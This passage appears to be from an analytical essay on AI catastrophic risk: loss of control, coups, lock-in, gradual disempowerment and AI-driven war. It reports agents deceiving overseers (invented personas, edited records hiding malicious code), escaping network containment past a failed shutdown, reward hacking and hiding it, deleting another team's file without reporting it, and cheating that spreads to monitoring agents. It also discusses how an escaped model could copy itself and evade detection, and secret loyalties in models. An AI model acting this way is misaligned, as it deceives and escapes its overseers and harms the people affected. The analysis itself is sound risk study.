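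Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic saw no model trying to copy itself elsewhere or pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the cause mainly operational, though that explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well. Even so, an agent that attacks the wrong company in a badly prepared exercise is further from escaping human control than OpenAI's agents were.

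AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

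The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The deception is especially relevant here because a system that can fool its overseers is much harder to stop. However, the agent was trying to complete a task AISI had set and did not try to break out of the test environment.

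All three organisations had switched off the usual filters and asked the models to hack, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. They are better evidence about oversight, because in each case the agents had been acting for days or months before anyone responsible understood what was happening.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

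OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. The company had relied on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

The failed shutdown is more worrying than the visit to a chatbot, which was a minor offence. The shutdown failed even though the alarm worked, which is evidence against the common claim that people could always turn a dangerous AI off. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A company that can halt its best models has not lost control of them, but this system helps only while the model runs on OpenAI's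 machines and somebody is willing to give the order.

### How often agents cheat

The July incidents began when agents tried to cheat on a test, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

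The security company Gray Swan has since measured cheating on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

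The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
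| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low figures at the top are encouraging. They suggest that models can become more capable without cheating frequently, and some come from the company whose agents had raided Hugging Face a few months earlier. But at a rate of 0.8%, an agent doing a million tasks would cheat about 8,000 times. An agent could also score low only because it recognises tests and behaves well in them.

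Gray Swan lists these results under "loss of control", which stretches the term. An agent that deletes another team's file has done damage, but people can restore the file or replace the agent. The results are relevant to permanent loss of control because minor misbehaviour may lead to more serious misbehaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

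### What would make the loss permanent

People regained control in every one of these cases. A loss of control would be permanent only if something stopped people from ever regaining it. Even then, it would not be an existential catastrophe unless it ruined humanity's future. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and argues that many would be far less severe than that.

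The most obvious obstacle to regaining control is that an AI system could copy itself. Suppose an escaped model has put copies of itself on computers around the world, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. With 100 copies, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all. With 500, the chance would be less than 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people might never be sure they had found every copy.

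However, survival alone would not give a copy control over anything. It would need expensive chips and steady electricity, and someone would have to pay for both or fail to notice the theft. Governments could look for large unexplained users of computing power. Until models became much cheaper to run, an escaped one might persist like a computer virus, causing trouble for years without threatening civilisation.

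Dependence on AI could make people unwilling to use the controls they still had. Grace and Young compare humans surrounded by advanced AI to a child monarch, who has official power but is less competent than the advisers. If AI systems ran hospitals, banks and power grids, shutting them all down might kill so many people that no government would dare. Grace and Young also give the counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power to software far better than they are at its job, and that they could make AI systems compete for their trust. Competition would be a safeguard only if people kept a choice of suppliers and some ability to manage without any of them for a while.

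Events could also move too quickly for people to respond. The September alarm took 15 minutes and the response took hours, which would be a long delay against a system that was spreading. AI can also help defenders respond faster, if they trust it to act before a person has reviewed the situation.

Better planning would do the most to help AI systems avoid detection. The July agents were easy to notice. OpenAI's caused an outage, and an AISI agent set off the alarm by using a service that disguises internet traffic. A system that understood how people would react might behave perfectly until they could no longer stop it, so the lack of any known case of patient, hidden scheming is only moderately reassuring. But such a system would have to carry out an enormously complex plan without rehearsing it, and one early mistake could give it away.

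Other AI systems might catch what people miss. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the July attack. This defense could work against a system trying to take control only if the monitoring agents refused to join it, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, cheating spread easily by example. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had passed, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

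In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found cheating in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% of the others. These agents were copying shortcuts on tasks, and an agent that does this might not help to overthrow its owner. Still, the result is a good reason to keep AI guards away from the messages of the agents they watch. Using guards from a different developer might also help, though models from different companies could share a weakness.

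The strongest obstacle to permanent AI control at present is that AI systems depend on human labour. People still mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines. RAND's team listed the ability to keep running without human maintainers among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and lasting control would require much the same. If an AI seized power today, the billions of people it depended on would have a reason to resist, and they could strike, sabotage it or wait for a breakdown. Grace and Young note that most colonised countries eventually gained independence from stronger powers.

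Capable robots would make AI systems much less dependent on people. An AI whose machines could mine, build and repair everything it needed would no longer need people's cooperation, and unlike the rulers of an empire, it would not necessarily age or change its mind. The claim that people could never regain control is therefore weakest now and will become stronger as machines take over physical work. A government that wanted to keep any loss of control reversible would have to track how much of the supply chain still needs people, as well as how capable the models are.

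## Could AI make a loss of human freedom permanent?

People could lose control of their future even if AI systems never take power for themselves. A group could use obedient AI to take control from everyone else, or people could gradually lose it over decades without any attack. Everyone might survive in both cases, but later generations would be worse off because they would live under conditions they had not chosen and could never change. Such an outcome would usually belong to Bostrom's class of flawed realization.

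Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who are still alive. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Suffering is not one of the conditions. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes, but they ruled for only four years. A mild and prosperous regime that nobody could ever remove might eventually do far more harm than the Khmer Rouge did, even though it would do much less in its first four years.

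Whether a permanent loss of freedom would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how much freedom is worth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future, though people could remain rich and healthy. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 units, a comfortable but disenfranchised one is worth 40, and extinction is worth nothing. Disenfranchisement would then lose 60% of the value that extinction would. On Greaves's test, that is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% of the loss from extinction, but not if it is 90%.

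### Rulers who no longer need other people

Anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

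*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The most direct method is to make AI loyal to a leader instead of to the law. Today, an order to arrest the opposition passes through many officials, each of whom can delay it, leak it or resign. A president who replaced those officials with AI systems built to obey the president would not face these obstacles.

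The loyalty could also be secret. An employee of an AI company, or a foreign spy, might train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody, then wait for armies and ministries to adopt it. Because AI models help build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass to later models without anyone inserting it again. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors miss them when they can only question the model.

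Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people in one company or government could have exclusive access to AI far ahead of everyone else's. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while their opponents had only older models to help them respond. A company has no army, so its leaders would have to build one, perhaps of robots and drones, or take over an existing one. An elected president would have an easier route, using AI to weaken the courts and elections one apparently legal step at a time.

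AI will probably replace some of the people who carry out repression much sooner than others. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of some 16 million. Language models could already do much of the reading and listening. But someone who wants to detain a parliament will still need people to make the arrests until machines can do that job reliably.

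*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards meant to rebuild the old power of refusal inside the new AI systems. Developers would train their models not to help anyone with a coup, including the developers' own executives. Outside auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and tighter security would make them harder to insert. Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups and disclose what their models could do. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and would buy it from more than one developer, so that no one could control a whole army through hidden loyalties in one company's models.

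These measures are sensible, but a model that can refuse unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful. If it accepts claims of legality too easily, it will help a usurper who has a good legal pretext, but if it rejects them too easily, it will disobey an elected government in an emergency. Requiring it to follow court rulings would help, unless the usurper has already packed the courts.

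The people best placed to stage a coup may also have the authority to switch off the safeguards. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar accepts that powerful people might remove protections that became inconvenient. But they would have to do so while others could still object, and an order to retrain the army's AI to stop refusing to help with a coup would be a fairly clear warning.

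### How long could such a regime last?

80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) says that even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades, and that resistance at home, war or a change of leader tends to bring them down. A successful coup would therefore be disastrous but probably temporary, unless AI also protected the new regime from these threats.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Early arguments that AI could cause it had little detailed support. The writer Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was based on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a detailed technical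 report. Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman later developed the idea in detail in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), concluding that an AGI-run institution powerful enough to defend itself against everyone else could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Their argument begins with the succession problem. A dictator dies, and the heirs want something else or fight one another. An AI system need not die, and it can store its aims as digital information, which it can copy and check. Suppose that each copy of an instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others. A single copy will probably change within a thousand years. With three copies, and a yearly check that restores the majority version, two of them must fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about

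3 × (1/1000)² = 3 in a million

With nine copies, five must fail together, and the chance of that drops to about one in 8 trillion. Rules can also become ambiguous as the world changes, so the regime could keep copies of the original AI systems and ask them what the rules were supposed to mean.

Resistance would also be harder, because AI could watch everyone and AI police would not change sides. Surveillance alone would not be enough to stop resistance. The Stasi knew an enormous amount about East Germans, but in October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig held back from a crowd of some 70,000 protesters, and within weeks the regime had opened the Berlin Wall. With an automated force, the decision to hold back would not have been up to the officers.

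However, a regime has to survive every threat, so removing most of them may not extend its life by much. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting 34 years, which roughly fits the historical pattern. Suppose AI eliminates revolts and succession crises, leaving only a 0.5% yearly chance of defeat in war. The regime then has even odds of lasting about 138 years. That would be terrible for several generations, but their descendants would regain control of their future. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its total yearly chance of falling below seven in ten million.

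Rival states are the most obvious remaining threat. Hadshar (2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns even 1%. AI could upset that balance. If one country with a quarter of the world economy grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 3%, it would have about 90% of the total after 14 years. Such a lead would be hard to keep if other countries could copy or steal the technology. The spread of powerful open-weight models makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also makes it harder for one group to stay far ahead.

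A regime might not need to conquer its rivals if they agreed to share power with it, or if every country ended up with its own permanent dictatorship. But those dictatorships would have to keep changing to compete with one another, which would make it hard for any of them to preserve one set of values forever.

The technology could also fail. The calculation about copies assumes that they fail independently, but nine identical systems share the same design flaws, so one exploit might work against all of them. Perfect copying would also preserve any mistake in the original instructions. Most importantly, the dictator needs AI that reliably does what it is told, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, as OpenAI's runaway agents showed in July 2026. If an automated army misunderstood its orders, the result would be a loss of control rather than a dictator's lock-in. Progress in making AI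 obedient therefore reduces the risk of losing control but makes lock-in more feasible.

Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that lock-in is possible in principle, but they do not show that anyone is likely to achieve it. A ruler would need world dominance, dependable AI and a firm wish to constrain future generations, probably all at about the same time. It is much more plausible that AI could help a dictatorship last a century than that it could make one permanent.

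### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could permanently lose their freedom without anyone seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot function without people, so they have to keep them alive, educated and fairly cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

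The economy depends on people's work, and people influence what it produces by spending their wages. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP, a share that has changed little in over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, companies that insisted on human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and people would have less influence over what it produces. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI automates the early tasks, then collapse before it has automated the last ones. If the model is right, a decade of good pay would give little assurance that wages won't collapse later.

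Disempowerment can be relative, meaning people may live well but lose influence, or absolute, meaning they may struggle to meet even basic needs.

| System | What has tied it to people | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn wages and spend them | People grow richer but make few of the decisions that matter | AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
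| Culture | Ideas that destroy the communities holding them tend to die out | Human art flourishes at the margins while AI produces most of what people see | Harmful ideologies spread among AI systems and no longer need human believers |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and apply most of the law | The state protects itself and treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

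The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who depend on these payments would have much less to bargain with, whereas a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and content. They compare a government funded by AI companies to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

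The comparison is useful but incomplete, because oil money seems more dangerous where institutions are already weak. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Much would therefore depend on how strong a country's institutions were when its people stopped being economically necessary.

Change in one system can also cause similar change in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and public attitudes will help them replace more. Hadshar described a version of this outcome to 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, people are getting rich, and the candidate who promises the nicest benefits wins, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what everyone believes.

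### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden, decisive catastrophes from accumulative risk. In the accumulative kind, harms build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The slow erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a collapse, and in their milder version the economy booms throughout.

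Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war. A society without the earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

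Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a wider collapse, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent. The blackouts would also disable much of the AI that had caused the collapse. Slow disempowerment is more worrying in this respect, because the systems that keep people powerless would keep running.

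### Would people notice and stop it?

In both gradual accounts, people resist surprisingly little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs organise, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were.

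Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI much more strictly than the United States does, and has stronger traditions of protecting workers. China's government keeps tight control of its economy. If people in one country lost their freedom, other countries could see what had happened and choose differently.

History supports this objection less than it first appears to. The Luddites noticed the machines and fought them, but the machines spread anyway. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Leaders who notice the danger may still press ahead, because they know that a country that held back might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the losses of control may be too subtle to detect before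 people have given up their authority. Even so, Jedlička is right that a forecast of global and permanent disempowerment has to explain why resistance would fail everywhere, but Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain resistance.

Human ownership is another reason to doubt that AI could make a loss of freedom permanent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets. In response to the worry about human disempowerment, it argues that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI. Human owners would also be unwilling to let an AI system spend their assets on its own aims. A landlord who leaves everything to a letting agent still owns the building and can dismiss the agent.

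Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise it. That weakens the owners' position, but owners who cannot follow every decision can still judge the results and change supplier. The larger weakness in relying on ownership is that most people own very little. If a few thousand shareholders kept firm control of AI while everyone else lost their wages, ownership would not protect most people from those shareholders, even though it had protected humanity from AI.

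People could realistically regain lost freedom as long as voters can remove a government and that government can tax, restrict or ban AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how fast this ability is shrinking, for example by measuring AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would give some warning. Voters could recover from a high figure on either measure, but they would find it hard to recover from losing the means to make a government obey an election result.

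A coup is a security matter in the usual sense because it has an attacker and a target. A hidden loyalty in a model is much like any other back door, so audits, access controls and divided command are suitable defences. The slow path has no attacker, and Chin classes it as unintentional and the work of many agents, with no single defining event. Calling it an AI security risk stretches the term, and security agencies have few tools against it. Tax, labour law and the design of democratic institutions are more relevant. If governments policed falling wages as a security threat, they might create the concentration of power that people should worry about.

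Both paths lead to the decision to automate the police and the army. A government might do this for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a neighbouring country. Automation would leave no soldiers to refuse an order, and if citizens had already lost their economic importance, they could no longer threaten to stop work either. A later ruler who wanted to cancel elections would already have the means to do it.

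## Could competition over AI lead to a catastrophic war?

A government that automates its army to keep up with a neighbour gives that neighbour a reason to automate further. Neither may want a war, but each can see the other's new weapons much more clearly than its intentions, so each side's defensive measures look to the other like preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It is usually milder when countries can count each other's weapons and when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones.

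AI capabilities are hard to observe from outside, and the same capabilities can serve both defence and attack. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images reveal little about how capable its models are, and a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. The balance of power could also shift quickly. If AI systems did most of the research that improves AI, each advance might speed up the next, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a country that seemed a few months behind might never catch up.

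Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would expose each country to the dangers of losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI it was racing to build. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers. They consider the third new and potentially far worse, because the AI might end up ruling.

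The fear of losing makes the other two dangers worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If two countries each independently took a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. With four countries, it would be 34%.

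Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the winner would spend its lead on safety.

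It is unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. A US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI in 2024, but Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that China may feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep describing a race, in which case a mistaken fear would have started a security dilemma.

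### Less time for nuclear decisions

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

A race would speed up military AI, and faster weapons would leave leaders less time for doubt. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders would choose from a menu of options written by an algorithm, with no creative way out on the list. People under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

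Rendall and colleagues grant that AI might sometimes judge better than a frightened human, but point out that AI abilities progress unevenly, so a system that was excellent at reading radar data could still miss something any diplomat would grasp. An enemy could also feed it misleading inputs. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's suggestion that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI programmed to treat both sides as perfectly rational might have made mistakes human officials avoided.

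In the worst case, a government would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A partial precedent is the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. A similar system might appeal to a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike. It could reassure that state's leaders enough to stop them from launching early, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

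Most nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The table gives recent statements collected in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Country | Statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
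| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with oversight by the highest leaders |
| China | White paper, 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapons systems stay under human control |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, 2022 | Human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
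| India | Speech in Geneva, 2026 | Nuclear decisions remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Support for human control, and a call for all nuclear states to endorse it |

The list includes no promise from Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear states. The American, British and French promises cover both decisions and the information that leads to them, while India's covers only decisions. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it.

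The governments have not agreed on any of these definitions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, found little clarity about what countries mean by human control. Russia has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. A country could keep most of the promises in the table even if its president had only six minutes to approve a machine's recommendation. The promises therefore offer real protection against an automatic launch, but much less against a launch that a person orders because of a machine's mistake.

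The US Congress has considered a firmer rule. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 says only that military AI "should not compromise" the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The House of Representatives' version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers, but its announcement did not mention the nuclear clause.

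Other parts of the Senate draft would do little to give a president more time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) reports that the draft, which the committee passed by 18 votes to 9, reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of land-based missiles and authorises two new nuclear weapons for regional wars. Kimball instead recommends abandoning plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and building automated "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Since someone in Petrov's position needs time to question a warning, lower alert levels might do as much good as a ban on AI launch decisions.

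### Uncertain strength and shifting power

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they sometimes cannot. Rendall and colleagues draw on his work to warn that AI could leave each side believing it would win.

Suppose that countries A and B dispute something worth 100 units, and that a war would do 10 units of damage to each. If both think that A has a 55% chance of winning, A expects 55 − 10 = 45 from a war and B expects 45 − 10 = 35. Any settlement that gives A between 45 and 65 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose that each country's own AI makes it more confident of winning, so that A puts its chances at 70% while B puts A's chances at only 40%. A will refuse anything below 60 and B will concede no more than 50, so no settlement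 is acceptable to both.

AI makes such disagreements likely because nobody can measure it well. A country may also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have compromised its weapons.

An expected shift in the balance of power can cause war even when both sides agree about it. Suppose that A and B are disputing something worth 100, and that a war would leave each side 10 worse off. They have even chances of winning today, but A's AI will raise its chances to 90% next year. B can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting and won't settle for less, so B can hope for 20 at most. A could promise to be generous, but B will have no way to hold A to the promise once A is stronger. B therefore has a reason to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

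If nuclear weapons raised each side's loss in a war from 10 to 200, B would do better to give up the whole prize next year than to attack today. The risk of war then depends on whether AI could reduce one side's losses by destroying or blocking the other's nuclear weapons.

Some analysts fear that it could, because a state might attack if AI let it escape nuclear retaliation, either by finding its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every warhead. Fearon argued in a 2025 RAND collection that countermeasures would defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arithmetic supports Fearon's view, since even a small failure rate would leave the attacker exposed. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently of the others, has only a 60% chance of finding them all,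 and a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. Similarly, a defence that stops 99% of 1,000 warheads lets ten through.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has imagined, a point RAND's critics also make. Their stronger reply is that even if Fearon is right about submarines, a government that wrongly believed its weapons were vulnerable might still launch them early in a crisis.

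In *Racing toward clarity*, an essay in the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support the idea that AGI could reduce misperception and miscalculation. In the example above, better information would help A and B agree on their chances and find a settlement. But it would not help with the second problem, and could make it worse. If it became clear that A would dominate next year, B would have more reason to attack this year. AI would also have to make the two sides' promises credible, perhaps by monitoring an arms agreement so closely that neither could cheat.

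### Would a country attack to stop a rival's AI?

Rendall and colleagues are fairly doubtful that competition over AI would lead to a catastrophic war. Many politicians still treat superintelligence as science fiction, and few would start a war over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. Bombs could destroy the rival's data centres, but the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and training a model looks harmless from the outside.

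The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon give that rival permanent dominance. But the evidence would be technical and disputed, and a government that held out for better evidence might wait too long to act.

A war over Taiwan requires fewer assumptions. China claims the island, and its dispute with the United States over it could already lead to war. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make control of the island more valuable. This could happen even if neither side believed in superintelligence, as long as both thought advanced chips mattered a great deal.

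### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) want governments to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

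Some argue that a rival's rush to superintelligence threatens other countries whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI, since it could lose control and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. They expect other countries to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that anticipates this has less reason to begin.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions cyberattacks, model poisoning (corrupting a model) and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, the threat of sabotage alone would persuade countries to avoid provocative projects. Unlike a race, this would slow both sides down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising for this reason, though they also describe its dangers.

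MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A country with nuclear weapons can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM a country has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. Countries therefore have a reason to act early, on incomplete evidence. Governments would also have to agree, at least roughly, on which projects justify sabotage. Otherwise, a company's ordinary training run could provoke an attack.

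Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. The threat would not deter a country that hid its project well, and a rival that overestimated the danger might attack needlessly. As algorithms improve, developers may need fewer of the large data centres that spies can find and missiles can hit.

Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Sabotage by hacking is relatively mild, and a government can deny it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Measures that protect model weights from theft would add to this resistance. A government that wanted both to protect its weights and to keep MAIM working would have to leave its best AI projects secure against criminals but open to sabotage by a foreign power. No government seems likely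 to choose that deliberately.

MAIM is perhaps more convincing as a forecast than as a plan. Countries have often sabotaged one another's weapons projects, and they may do the same with AI whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. If they do, agreed warnings, inspections and ways to communicate in a crisis would make accidental escalation less likely.

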